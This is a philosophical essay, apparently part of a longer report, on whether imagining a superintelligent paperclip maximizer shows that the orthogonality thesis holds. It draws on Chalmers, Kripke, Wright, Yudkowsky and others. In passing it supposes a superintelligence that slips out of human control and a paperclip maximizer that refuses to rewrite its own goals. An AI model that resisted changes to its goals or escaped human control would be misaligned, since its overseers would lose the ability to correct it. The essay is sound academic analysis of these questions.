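Chalmers also distinguishes negative from positive conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning fails to rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Bostrom's 2012 wording, that one can easily conceive of a sand-counting AI, suggests the positive kind, while the later wording, that there is nothing paradoxical about such an AI, suggests only the negative kind. At first glance, positive conceivability is better evidence of possibility, since failing to notice a contradiction takes no effort.

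The remaining distinction, between primary and secondary conceivability, concerns how we treat the situation we imagine. In the imagined world discussed earlier, the lakes contain a different drinkable liquid, which philosophers call XYZ. If we suppose that our own lakes are like that, we should conclude that water is XYZ. But if we keep in mind that our lakes contain H2O, then on Kripke's view the imagined lakes contain no water. So "water is not H2O" is *primarily* conceivable, because it is true in a coherent situation that we treat as actual. It is not *secondarily* conceivable, because it is not true in any situation that we treat as a way things might have been.

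The same distinction applies to possibility. A claim is primarily possible if it is true in some possible world when we consider that world as actual, and secondarily possible if it is true in some possible world when we consider that world as counterfactual. Philosophers usually use "metaphysical possibility" to mean secondary possibility.

With these terms, Chalmers can state a more careful version of the second premise:

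*Ideal primary conceivability entails primary possibility.*

He calls it CP+ when the conceivability is positive and CP− when it is negative. CP− is at least as strong as CP+, because whatever is ideally positively conceivable is also ideally negatively conceivable. He argues that the familiar counterexamples refute neither version. Euler's conjecture seemed conceivable for two centuries, but it was never ideally conceivable. A world with XYZ in its lakes is possible, but it is wrong to describe it as a world where water is not H2O.

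None of this establishes the nomological reading, which concerns physical possibility. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that conceivability entails physical possibility, since we can easily conceive of an object that travels faster than light. A proof that the paperclip maximizer is ideally conceivable would leave the question of whether our physics allows one as open as before.

Necessitarians believe that our laws hold in every possible world, which might close this gap, but they cannot use the argument at all. They must say that the faster-than-light object is conceivable yet exists in no possible world, and this contradicts the second premise.

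### Filling in the scene

The first premise needs more than a mental picture. *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes the philosopher Stephen Yablo's 1993 account, on which I can conceive of something if I can imagine a world that I take to verify it. Chalmers builds on this account and holds that a situation verifies a claim only if thinking the situation through reveals that the claim is true in it. Imagining evidence for the claim is not enough; for example, if I imagine reliable witnesses testifying that a man committed a murder, he might still be innocent in the situation I have imagined.

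Peter van Inwagen has argued that, by this standard, philosophers know much less about remote possibilities than they think. One of his examples is a naturally purple cow. A philosopher will confidently say that there could be one, without having considered whether a cow's DNA could carry the instructions for making any purple pigment. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) retells another of his examples, transparent iron. We can easily imagine a scientist at a Nobel ceremony holding up a sample and thanking everyone for their help in creating transparent iron. But the sample in this scene could be something else, so the scene does not verify that transparent iron exists.

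The usual picture of the paperclip maximizer has the same problem as the picture of the Nobel ceremony. It contains a machine, a landscape covered in paperclips and perhaps some frightened people. But the machine might be quite stupid and follow instructions from a clever owner, or it might be brilliant and make paperclips because someone pays it to.

To verify that the machine is superintelligent, the scene has to specify what the machine can do in general. One successful run is not enough, because a fixed list of moves that happened to suit the circumstances would produce the same run. The machine must also cope when the steel runs out, when people set traps for it, and when it meets problems nobody has met before. In the standard argument that AI threatens human existence, as the philosophers Müller and Cannon formulate it, superintelligent levels are those at which humans lose control,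 so being able to run a very efficient factory would not be enough.

Imagining that paperclips are the machine's final goal requires as much care. A machine that makes paperclips under orders, or as a step in a plan to take over the steel industry, might cover the landscape with them just as fast. We therefore have to imagine a machine that would keep making paperclips even if they were no longer useful for anything else, would give up its other advantages whenever they conflicted with having more paperclips, and pursues nothing else for its own sake.

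An opponent may also grant that a machine could start out wanting paperclips but deny that it would still want them once it had learned what suffering is and read all of moral philosophy. A superintelligence would presumably learn such things quickly, so the defender should extend the imagined scene to include what happens next. The machine might understand it all and be unmoved, or it might predict and plan superbly but lack some faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. Bostrom allows for the second kind of machine. He says that an agent might have impeccable instrumental rationality without that faculty, and that even a superintelligence need not be fully rational about means and ends in every domain. The defender needs only one coherent way to continue the scene, so it would not be enough for an opponent to prove that full moral understanding always motivates. That proof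 would exclude the first kind of machine but not the second.

Van Inwagen might also ask how the machine works inside. The purple cow requires facts about DNA because nothing is a cow without the right biology, and transparent iron requires facts about crystals because it has to be iron. A paperclip maximizer has to satisfy fewer conditions. On the metaphysical reading, it can be made of any material and obey any laws, so the imagined scene needs no particular circuits, but it does need some internal organization that would produce the machine's skill and direct it at paperclips. Saying that the machine plans extremely well implies that it has such an organization but doesn't describe it. A mathematical specification like AIXI, which *General purpose intelligence* appeals to, would describe it better than a mental picture can.

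Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri dispute van Inwagen's skepticism in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. They argue that it assumes Yablo's account, and they raise two problems for that account which they think undermine his argument. *Modal epistemology made concrete* says only that van Inwagen's discussion seems driven by the idea that conceiving is the main candidate for a way to learn about remote possibilities. If there are other ways to learn what is possible, the sketchiness of an imagined scene matters less, but it is still a problem for anyone whose only evidence is that scene.

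### Could intelligence be like water?

Even a very detailed imagined paperclip maximizer might mislead us in the way that imagining water without H2O does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Illusions* says that a person who finds something impossible to be possible is subject to a modal illusion, and it traces the most discussed examples to Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*.

One of them concerns the planet Venus. People once called the "star" of the evening sky Hesperus and the one in the morning sky Phosphorus, and it took observation and calculation to find out that they are the same planet. Nothing can be distinct from itself, so Hesperus could not have been a different planet from Phosphorus. Yet we seem able to imagine astronomers discovering that they were two bodies. *Counter-Conceivability Again* (Crispin Wright, 2018) describes Kripke's explanation, which is that we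 have imagined a body that looks exactly as Hesperus does in the evening but is not Phosphorus. Wright calls such a lookalike an epistemic counterpart. XYZ is an epistemic counterpart of water because it passes all the everyday tests for water without being water.

The question for the second premise is whether intelligence has epistemic counterparts too. Kripke thought that pain has none, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense also seems to have none, but for a different reason, which is that it is just skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine that seems to have this skill in a demonstration might not have it. But if a machine does have it in every kind of situation, no later discovery about its materials could show that it was unintelligent.

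Chalmers gives a general test for when primary and secondary possibility can differ, as they do in Kripke's examples. If a claim is true in the same worlds whether we consider them as actual or as counterfactual, then it is primarily possible exactly when it is secondarily possible. "Water is not H2O" fails this test because the word "water" is tied to the stuff in our own lakes. Bostrom's definition is by function and has no such tie, so Kripke's examples give little reason to doubt the second premise in this case.

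There would be more reason to doubt that imagining a paperclip maximizer shows one is possible if "intelligence" named a natural kind, as "water" does. The word would then refer to whatever process underlies clever behavior in humans and other animals, and scientists might discover that this process necessarily involves certain values. If they did, a paperclip maximizer without those values would only seem intelligent, as pyrite only looks like gold.

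*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes fairly close to this view when it traces perception, learning and reasoning to evolution. But it also defines intelligence by function, as the knowledge, heuristics and reasoning abilities that an agent uses to achieve its goals, and a machine with no evolutionary history could satisfy that definition. To infer a metaphysical impossibility from the paper's evidence, a critic would have to add that intelligence could not have arisen any other way, or that anything that arose another way would not be intelligence.

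Even if the critic does add that anything else would not be intelligence, there would still be a possible world, as with XYZ, in which a machine out-plans every human and covers the planet in paperclips. Our only mistake would be to call the machine intelligent. To rule out the machine itself, the critic has to show that nothing could combine that skill at planning with that goal, whatever we call the skill.

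The concept of a final goal may be less purely functional than the concept of intelligence. On some theories of the mind, a state is about paperclips only if it has the right history, such as past contact with paperclips. On these theories, a machine that came to be wired in exactly the right way by accident would not want paperclips, no matter how many it made. A defender can easily repair the argument by adding whatever history the theory requires, because the first premise leaves open how the machine came to exist.

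### Wright on what our concepts leave out

Kripke's explanation of the Venus case assumes that we never genuinely conceive of what is metaphysically impossible. Morato (2023), in *Kripkean conceivability and epistemic modalities*, shows that this assumption causes a problem when combined with two others. One is that whatever we cannot conceive is epistemically impossible. The other is that epistemic possibility and necessity are duals, so that a claim is epistemically necessary if its denial is epistemically impossible. For example, it is metaphysically necessary that water is H2O, so by Kripke's assumption we cannot conceive of this being false. Its denial is therefore epistemically impossible, which makes the claim itself epistemically necessary. The same reasoning applies to every metaphysical necessity. But Kripke argued that people had to discover some of these truths by observation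 and could not rule out the alternatives until then, so at least one of the three assumptions must be given up.

Wright gives up the claim about conceiving. He begins with what he calls the Counter-Conceivability Principle, which says that a lucid, detailed conception of how a proposition might be false is a good but defeasible reason to think that it could be false. Someone who uses the paperclip maximizer against the belief that intelligence must bring morality relies on a principle of this kind. The obvious objection is that only our concepts limit what we can conceive, while metaphysical possibility depends on the natures of things, which our concepts may capture incompletely.

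Wright supports the protest with an example about himself. Many philosophers think that nobody could have had different biological parents. Yet Wright can imagine, in as much detail as he likes, that he came from another world, like Superman, and that he finds this out tomorrow. Kripke's explanation does not fit this case, because Wright does not identify himself by surface features that a lookalike might share, and so he cannot have mistaken someone else for himself. He concludes that he has clearly conceived of something impossible, which he can do because the concept he expresses with "I" includes nothing about his origins. He argues that conceivability is a good guide to metaphysical possibility only when our concepts adequately reflect the essential nature of what we imagine.

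Bostrom's definition largely meets this condition, since a concept of a skill specifies what having the skill consists in. But it may not specify everything that having the skill requires. For example, we can easily picture a program that examines any other program, with any input, and correctly reports whether it will ever stop running. This description is entirely functional, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. A functional definition therefore removes the worry about hidden chemistry, but the description may still contain a contradiction we haven't noticed.

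Another of Wright's examples uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wright imagines a skeptic who still pictures someone finding a counterexample. The skeptic can picture the mathematicians' shock and the search for the mistake in Wiles's proof, but not the actual numbers. Bob Hale, Wright's long-time collaborator, thought the skeptic has conceived only of people *believing* there is a counterexample. Wright replies that the skeptic knows exactly what a counterexample would be and would recognize one if someone wrote it down, so it is hard to fault the conception for being vague. Neither doubts that a counterexample is impossible.

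We imagine a superintelligence in much the same way. We stipulate that it out-thinks everyone, but we cannot think all its thoughts, because if we could, it would not be far beyond us. We could recognize its successes, as the skeptic could recognize a counterexample. But the skeptic's scene is impossible because of the numbers it leaves out. Our scene likewise leaves out what a superintelligence would come to understand, which is where critics who think understanding brings moral motivation locate the impossibility. This is the most serious weakness in the first premise.

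The critics still have to show that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible. They cannot reply that nobody has really conceived of one on the grounds that there couldn't be one. Wright objects to a similar argument in the debate about pain. If we have to know whether something is possible before we can tell whether anyone has really conceived of it, then conceiving can never teach us what is possible.

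### How much the argument supports

Wright still counts a lucid and detailed conception as evidence of possibility, though fallible evidence. The conception may hide a conceptual impossibility too subtle for an ordinary, competent thinker to notice, or it may depend on concepts that misrepresent or omit part of a thing's nature. He also suggests that we may not need positive evidence of possibility, because we could treat a claim as possible by default until someone gives grounds for thinking that a necessary truth rules it out. This would put the burden of proof on those who deny that there could be a paperclip maximizer, but we would only be assuming that one is possible while the question is unsettled, not showing that it is.

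Being able to conceive of something is stronger evidence that it is possible when more people have tried and failed to find a contradiction in it. Chalmers thinks that a positively imagined situation that survives reasonably searching examination is an extremely good guide to (primary) possibility, with very rare exceptions. Bostrom published his early version of the paperclip maximizer in 2003, and many able critics have examined the idea since. Most of the serious objections depend on further premises about moral knowledge and motivation, and do not derive a contradiction from the description alone. The idea's survival of this criticism is better evidence that such a machine is possible than the first impression that it makes sense.

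There are exceptions, however. Gottlob Frege built a theory of sets on logical principles that seemed sound, and published the first volume of his system in 1893. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that these principles led to a contradiction. They implied that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

If Chalmers's principle is true, and if intelligence and final goals have no hidden natures, then an ideally conceivable paperclip maximizer is metaphysically possible. The coherence reading and the metaphysical reading would then be either both true or both false for this agent. The principle is controversial, and Mizrahi and Morrow argue in *Does Conceivability Entail Metaphysical Possibility?* that it is self-defeating.

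Even if ideal conceivability entails possibility, that principle is hard to use. To call the paperclip maximizer ideally conceivable is to say that no better reasoning would ever overturn the judgment that it is coherent, and nobody can check this directly. Chalmers points out that there may not even be an ideal reasoner to consult, since for every possible reasoner there might be a better one. Anyone who relies on the principle therefore needs grounds for expecting that no contradiction will turn up. To get them, they have to argue about what prediction and planning require, and whether any of it conflicts with wanting only paperclips.

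## Parallel arguments that seem to prove too much

Critics of the orthogonality thesis can test the argument from imagination by applying it to other agents. If picturing a superintelligent paperclip maximizer shows that one could exist, then picturing any other strange mind should show that it could exist too. So critics look for a mind that is just as easy to picture but that we have good reason to think is impossible, or at least too flawed to be very capable. If there is such a mind, picturing a paperclip maximizer does little to show that one could exist.

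One possible parallel is that we can imagine a being far cleverer than any human that rejects evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else. Yet hardly anyone expects a superintelligence to reject evolution, because the general ability to weigh evidence that makes it clever should also lead it to accept the theory. Critics say that the same ability should lead it to see that paperclips are not worth pursuing.

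This example is a stronger objection to a claim about what to expect than to a claim about what is possible. Some very able people reject evolution, so such a mind is possible at human levels of intelligence. At higher levels, whether it is possible depends on how the false belief affects the agent's predictions. A creationist who infers that bacteria will never become resistant to antibiotics predicts badly. But in 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world recently, complete with fossils and other traces of a past that never happened. Someone who believes this expects to dig up the same fossils as a biologist does. A superintelligence could apparently share Gosse's belief and still predict and plan superbly. The critic has therefore described an agent that is unlikely but still possible, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't require its agents to be likely.

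### The number of possible minds

The parity objection is more damaging to another popular argument, which appeals to the size of the space of possible minds. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a companion page to Yudkowsky's entry, describes an enormous space of designs in which all the humans who ever lived are a single tiny dot. It concludes that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. Yudkowsky argues that if a million bits are enough to describe each mind, there are 2^1,000,000 descriptions, a number with 301,030 digits, so "some mind has this property" has that many chances to be true and "no mind has this property" has that many chances to be false. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many.

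The argument treats minds like lottery tickets. Suppose that each of N designs has an independent chance c of being a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. The probability that at least one of them is a winner is

1 − (1 − c)ᴺ

When N has 301,030 digits, this is almost exactly 1 even if c is one in a trillion trillion.

But the chances may not be independent. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compares the argument to claiming that some integer must have two distinct prime factorizations "because there are so many integers". For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, and no other collection of primes multiplies to 12. There are infinitely many other integers, but a short proof shows that none of them has a second factorization either. If there were exceptions, one of them would be the smallest. Any prime in its first factorization would divide the product of the primes in its second.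 A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so it would have to be one of the primes in the second factorization. Cancelling it from both would leave a smaller number with two different factorizations, which contradicts the choice of the smallest.

The proof excludes every integer at once by using something that all integers have in common. A theorem about intelligence might exclude every superintelligent paperclip maximizer in the same way. Let t be the probability that there is such a theorem, and let c now be the chance for each design if there isn't. The probability of at least one winner becomes

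(1 − t)(1 − (1 − c)ᴺ)

This can never exceed 1 − t, however large N is. Someone who doubts orthogonality thinks t is high, and counting designs gives them no reason to lower it. Infinitely many designs would not help either, since there are infinitely many even numbers and none is odd.

Geraschenko says that mind space, like the integers, is "vast, but not arbitrary", and suspects there are theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky concedes in reply that anyone who treated the size argument as conclusive would be "proving much too much". In his own entry, he says that for a doubter the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. He keeps it because it corrects the habit of thinking of AI as a foreign tribe whose customs we have yet to learn. The argument works against someone who simply assumes that all AIs will want the same thing,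 but not against someone with a reason to think that all sufficiently intelligent minds would share some goal.

### Believing that 2 + 2 = 5

Yudkowsky also raises an arithmetical version of the objection to his own view. If there are so many possible minds that some want paperclips, some should also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The sum is true in no possible world, but a mind that believes it is clearly possible, since a small child might. The question is whether a superintelligence could believe it, and a doubter may think that any such mind would have to be weak or defective in other ways.

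Like the size argument, some other arguments for orthogonality seem to prove too much. For example, something inside a mind causes it to judge that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, so a mind with different causes inside it could judge the opposite. But as Yudkowsky points out, the same is true of the judgment that 2 + 2 = 4. To answer this objection, he needs a relevant difference between strange goals and false beliefs, and he offers several.

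The first concerns planning. An agent that wants paperclips has as much use for science as an agent that wants people to be happy, because both need to know what their actions will lead to. But a false belief about arithmetic makes an agent's predictions wrong. If it believes that 2 + 2 = 5 and loads two coils of steel onto a truck and then two more, it will expect five to arrive. It also can't confine the error to one sum, because subtracting 4 from both sides of 2 + 2 = 5 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides of that by any number makes the number equal zero. The agent could avoid this only by giving up ordinary rules of arithmetic or by never using the belief, which would then, like Gosse's, have no effect on its predictions.

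Yudkowsky connects this difference with Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". He says that we can vary an agent's preferences without changing its predictions about quarks because no ranking of better and worse exists among the quarks. This does not fully explain the difference, since numbers are not among the quarks either. The difference arises because physicists need arithmetic to predict what quarks will do, but do not need to know which outcomes are best. An agent does need some ranking to decide which experiments to run, but wanting paperclips supplies one.

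This reply goes beyond bare conceivability because it gives a reason to expect no conflict between the skill and the goal. An agent uses its beliefs about arithmetic in nearly every prediction, but it can use its final goal only to rank the outcomes it has predicted. The reply only shows that wanting paperclips doesn't make the agent worse at finding things out. A good reasoner might still learn truths about what is worth wanting, and learning them might change what it wants.

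Yudkowsky's next reply concerns reflection. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he does not want. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to rewrite itself to care about people, because there would then be fewer paperclips. This argument does not carry over to beliefs, where it would be that someone who thinks the sky is green will refuse to become someone who thinks it is blue, because they expect the new belief to be false. A sensible agent thinks only that the sky is very *probably* green and knows that a sensor would give different readings under a green sky and a blue one, so it has a reason to look. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on a sensor reading, since it does not expect this to lead to more paperclips.

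This reply has two weaknesses. First, observation can correct a false belief only if the agent gives the truth some probability. If the agent starts out certain that the sky is not blue, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence) keeps its probability that the sky is blue at zero, whatever it observes. Second, what an agent comes to understand might change its goal without the agent choosing the change, even though the Gandhi example shows that an agent guided by its current goal would not choose to change it. Critics who think that moral knowledge motivates have this kind of unchosen change in mind.

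Yudkowsky's best reply is that some agent designs leave the choice of goal open. For example, a program could have one part that predicts the outcome of each action and another that scores those outcomes, and take the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. A programmer could change its goal by replacing the scoring rule and leaving the predictor as it is. No comparable design that is simple and effective lets the programmer choose what 2 + 2 equals. A working specification of such an agent is much better evidence than a mental picture because it shows how the skill and the goal fit together, though how much it proves depends on its details.

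### Circular preferences and phlogiston

Geraschenko also mentions powerful agents with circular preferences, which the size argument supports just as well as it supports paperclip maximizers. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it will pay for a cherry, then a banana, then the apple again. It now has what it started with but is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

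People sometimes prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, so such circular preferences are possible. But an agent that maximizes a utility function cannot have them, because it gives each outcome a number and always prefers the higher number. Apples would need a higher number than bananas, bananas a higher number than cherries, and cherries a higher number than apples, so the number for apples would have to be higher than itself. Someone could easily picture a utility maximizer with circular preferences and never notice this contradiction.

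This is a small example of the kind of theorem Geraschenko expects. It doesn't rule out the paperclip maximizer, because ranking outcomes by their number of paperclips can't produce a circle. Yudkowsky says that his reflection argument does not support circular preferences either. He doesn't explain why, but presumably an agent able to rewrite itself would notice the lost cents and have a reason to break the circle. The exception therefore gives no reason to expect a theorem that also rules out paperclip maximizers, though it does show that such a theorem would have to derive a conflict from the structure of the goal or from what intelligence requires.

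Geraschenko's phlogiston maximizer raises a different problem, because its goal is to maximize something that doesn't exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and a superintelligence would presumably discover that they were wrong. Geraschenko asks whether a paperclip maximizer might similarly interpret the word "paperclip" loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

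Yudkowsky thinks that the phlogiston maximizer and the paperclip maximizer are on a par. That seems right as far as possibility is concerned, because learning that there is no phlogiston doesn't give the agent anything else to want. It might keep looking for phlogiston forever, in case the chemists were wrong. But if it became certain that no action would produce any, its goal would give it no reason to prefer one action over another. New knowledge can thus make a goal useless as a guide without replacing it. This is unlikely to happen with paperclips, because better physics explains what they are made of without showing that there are none. Whether static electricity counts as a paperclip depends on whether the agent wanted bent pieces of wire or anything that holds paper together, and it could pursue either without caring about people.

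### The mirror argument

The parallels so far use imagination to support agents that a defender of orthogonality might prefer to exclude. Another parallel uses it to refute the thesis itself. Universalist moral internalism is the view that any agent who understands what is right must be motivated to do it. Suppose someone finds this view conceivable, and also finds it conceivable that no mind could become superintelligent without understanding what is right. Let M be the combined claim:

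*Every superintelligent agent understands the good, and every agent that understands the good wants it for its own sake.*

If M is true, there is no superintelligence that wants only paperclips. If M is *necessarily* true, written □M, there could not be one. The principle that whatever is conceivable is possible now gives the following argument:

1. It is conceivable that □M.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
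3. So it is possible that □M, or ◇□M.
4. If ◇□M, then □M.
5. So □M, and a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible.

The fourth step is a theorem of S5, the system of modal logic that philosophers most often use for metaphysical possibility. In S5, what is possible does not vary from world to world, so if M is necessary in one possible world, it is true in all of them. The step also follows from the axiom that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Applied to the denial of M, the axiom is

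◇¬M → □◇¬M

Reversing the conditional and negating both sides gives

¬□◇¬M → ¬◇¬M

Because "possibly" and "necessarily" are duals, the left side is equivalent to ◇□M and the right side to □M.

The original argument uses the same second premise to show that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, and therefore that M is *not* necessary. Accepting both arguments means accepting a contradiction.

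This report applies the pattern to orthogonality, but the pattern comes from other debates. Chalmers discusses Yablo's version, in which it seems conceivable both that an omniscient being exists necessarily and that no such being does. He also discusses a version about whether consciousness is physical. The pattern requires a claim about necessity, because imagining a superintelligence that loves the good would show at most that one is possible, which the orthogonality thesis already allows.

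If the second premise is true, the paperclip maximizer and □M cannot both be ideally conceivable, even if both seem conceivable. *The Conceivability Wars* (Cortesi 2026) makes this point about a similar standoff over consciousness and describes several responses. One can keep the premise and expect further reasoning or evidence to show that one of the two ideas is incoherent. One can also give up the premise, accept that both ideas are ideally conceivable, and decide between them on other grounds, or remain agnostic if there are none.

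Chalmers keeps the premise but doubts that a necessarily existing God is conceivable, except in the weak sense that we can't immediately rule it out. To conceive of such a God, we have to conceive of every possible world as containing it, even though a world without it is also conceivable. That amounts to conceiving that Chalmers's principle is false, and he thinks ideal reasoning would show the principle to be true. A defender of orthogonality can say the same about □M, which requires every possible world to lack a paperclip maximizer even though a world with one seems conceivable. But this reply assumes that a world with a paperclip maximizer would still be conceivable after ideal reasoning. A critic who could derive □M from what intelligence and moral understanding involve would show that assumption to be false.

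Chalmers also considers a more modest reply, restricting the principle to claims about what happens within a world and excluding claims about what is possible or necessary. This blocks the mirror argument, because □M is a claim about all worlds. The principle would still apply to the paperclip scene, which describes one agent in one world. He calls the restriction defensible but prefers to keep the stronger principle. He thinks rejecting S5 is unpromising.

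### Turning Chalmers's principle against itself

Mizrahi and Morrow use similar reasoning to attack CP+ itself, the principle that ideal positive conceivability entails possibility. They ask us to imagine intelligent beings whose judgments of possibility are systematically defective, rather like the oddly specific perceptual deficits of some stroke patients. Even after ideal reflection, these beings can conceive of certain impossible things. If we can conceive of such beings, we can conceive that CP+ is false, so by CP+ itself, it is possible that CP+ is false. By S5, this is necessarily possible, and Mizrahi and Morrow conclude that conceivability is not conclusive evidence of possibility, which contradicts CP+.

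The example is questionable because it is hard to see how beings with such a defect could reason ideally. Chalmers discusses a man who judges that 7 + 5 is 14 because someone has tampered with his thinking, and says the tampering makes the man a less than ideal reasoner. The same seems true of these beings.

Mizrahi and Morrow's other argument is closer to the mirror argument. They imagine a perfect, all-powerful deity that controls every event and has all its attributes necessarily. Its actions follow from its attributes, so everything that happens in its world happens necessarily and no other world is possible. We can still conceive of other worlds, so CP+ would be necessarily false. If this deity is conceivable, then CP+ implies that it is possible that CP+ is necessarily false, and in S5 it follows that CP+ is false.

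Here too, a natural reply is to restrict the principle to what happens within a world. Mizrahi and Morrow answer that they are only describing one being in one possible world, and that the consequences for other worlds follow from the description. But the description says that the deity has its attributes *necessarily*, which is already a claim about other worlds, so the restricted principle would not apply to it.

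They also criticize the weaker view that conceivability is good evidence of possibility, which is closer to what most people who appeal to the paperclip maximizer need. If logic were the only limit on what is possible, they argue, everything conceivable would be possible and conceivability would be conclusive evidence. Anyone who thinks the evidence is fallible must therefore believe in brute metaphysical laws that rule out some coherent things. We can't know how many things such laws rule out, so we can't say how good the evidence is.

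This is a problem for someone who thinks that even *ideal* conceivability is fallible. But people who picture a paperclip maximizer are not ideal reasoners, and they can be wrong because they have missed a contradiction, as Frege did. So they can treat what they picture as fallible evidence without believing in brute metaphysical laws.

### A mirror argument without necessity

The restricted principle would not stop every mirror argument. In *The anti-zombie argument*, Frankish (2007) replies to Chalmers's argument about consciousness by imagining "anti-zombies", conscious beings that are physically just like us and have nothing non-physical added. If anti-zombies are possible, then beings physically like us are conscious in every possible world. This conclusion covers all worlds, but Frankish points out that we only have to imagine one in which consciousness is nothing over and above the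 physical, for example because each experience is identical with some physical event.

A critic of orthogonality could similarly imagine a superintelligence whose concern for the good consists entirely in its skill at prediction and planning. If such a mind is possible, the same skill brings the same concern wherever it occurs, and no agent with exactly that skill could want only paperclips. This would not by itself refute the thesis, because there may be many ways to be superintelligent and the defender needs only one that is compatible with wanting only paperclips. The critic would have to imagine that *every* way of being superintelligent brings concern for the good, which is much harder to picture in a single scene. Frankish's argument doesn't have this weakness, since a zombie and an anti-zombie have exactly the same physical features.

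It is also unclear whether the imagined mind makes sense. Sepetyi argues in *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not* that the idea of an anti-zombie is plausibly incoherent. To defend the idea, a materialist would have to hold that the facts about consciousness can be deduced from the physical facts by reasoning alone. But then zombies would already be inconceivable, and the anti-zombie argument would be unnecessary. The critic of orthogonality has a similar problem. Without an account of how skill at planning could amount to concern for the good, the critic may have imagined only a clever machine that also happens to be kind. An account that covered every way of being superintelligent would refute the thesis without any appeal to imagination.

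## Could intelligence and moral motivation be necessarily connected?

The best-known attempt at such an account comes from moral philosophy:

1. There are objective moral truths, and they condemn turning the world into paperclips.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would grasp those truths.
3. Any agent that grasps them is motivated to act on them.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent wants only paperclips.

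The first premise is a form of moral realism. The third is universalist moral internalism, called "universalist" because it covers every possible agent, not just humans or the psychologically normal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls a similar set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of it but gives it some probability because philosophers still dispute every part.

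To refute the metaphysical reading, the premises have to hold in every possible world. Write Sx for "x is superintelligent", Kx for "x grasps the moral truths" and Mx for "x is motivated to act on them". The argument is then

□∀x(Sx → Kx), □∀x(Kx → Mx), therefore □∀x(Sx → Mx)

If either premise were true only in our world, perhaps because of how people happen to build machines, the conclusion would apply only to our world. It would not refute the metaphysical reading of the thesis, which requires only one suitable agent in some possible world.

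The strength of the motivation also matters. Suppose an agent cares a little about doing right and a million times more about paperclips. Strictly speaking, it is not a paperclip maximizer, because it has a second final goal, but it could still kill people to make paperclips. The third premise rules out this agent only if it includes the claim that moral motivation overrides all other motivation, which very few philosophers believe. Häggström's version does include this claim, because his internalism compels the agent to act as morality requires.

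Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 percent of the specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41 percent favored internalism and 45 percent its rival, externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Moreover, many internalists claim only that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some other condition that a machine might not meet.

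### Would a superintelligence find the moral truths?

Even if there are moral truths, it does not follow that anyone will learn them or care about them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and machines will agree about them. It adds that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whatever its designers wanted. But it also points out that agents can break moral rules, unlike physical laws, and that we can praise or blame agents only because they can break these rules. This is compatible with a genuine moral agent knowing the rules and breaking them.

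The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, defends the second premise by appealing to general reasoning. In the most worrying scenarios, a machine becomes dangerous by becoming *generally* intelligent. Means-ends reasoning is only one part of general rationality, so we have no more reason to expect the machine to have that part alone than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. To take over the world, it would have to learn calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be a married bachelor. Such things aren't learned by observation. If the machine can work them out by reasoning, it should be able to work out the moral truths too.

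The comparison between moral knowledge and calculus is weaker than it looks. A machine that gets calculus wrong will mispredict where its rockets land, so any good enough planner has to get it right. But the planner can predict who will suffer, how much, and what they will do to stop it without ever learning that suffering is bad.

In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that even Parfit's kind of moral realism doesn't imply that intelligent agents will converge on the moral truth. He distinguishes *procedural* rationality (roughly, intelligence), which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from *substantive* rationality (roughly, wisdom), which is responding correctly to the reasons there are. He pictures the possible sets of beliefs as a spider web with many clusters, each as coherent as possible. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands toward one of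 them. But nothing about the true cluster distinguishes it from the ideally coherent false ones, so a thinker that starts in the wrong place may never reach the truth, however well it reasons.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that reasoning lets us grasp deep new truths as well as make existing beliefs coherent. Human reasoning may do this, but the second premise requires *every* possible superintelligence to have this power of insight. It is hard to see why skill at prediction and planning would always bring it, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't seem to claim that it would. Another commenter, Brendan Mooney, suggested that the real issue was whether a very smart being would be *likely* to accept obvious moral truths, since nothing seemed impossible about one that didn't. Bentham's Bulldog agreed. The post gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 percent, but that doubt is about what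 to expect from superintelligent machines, not about what could exist.

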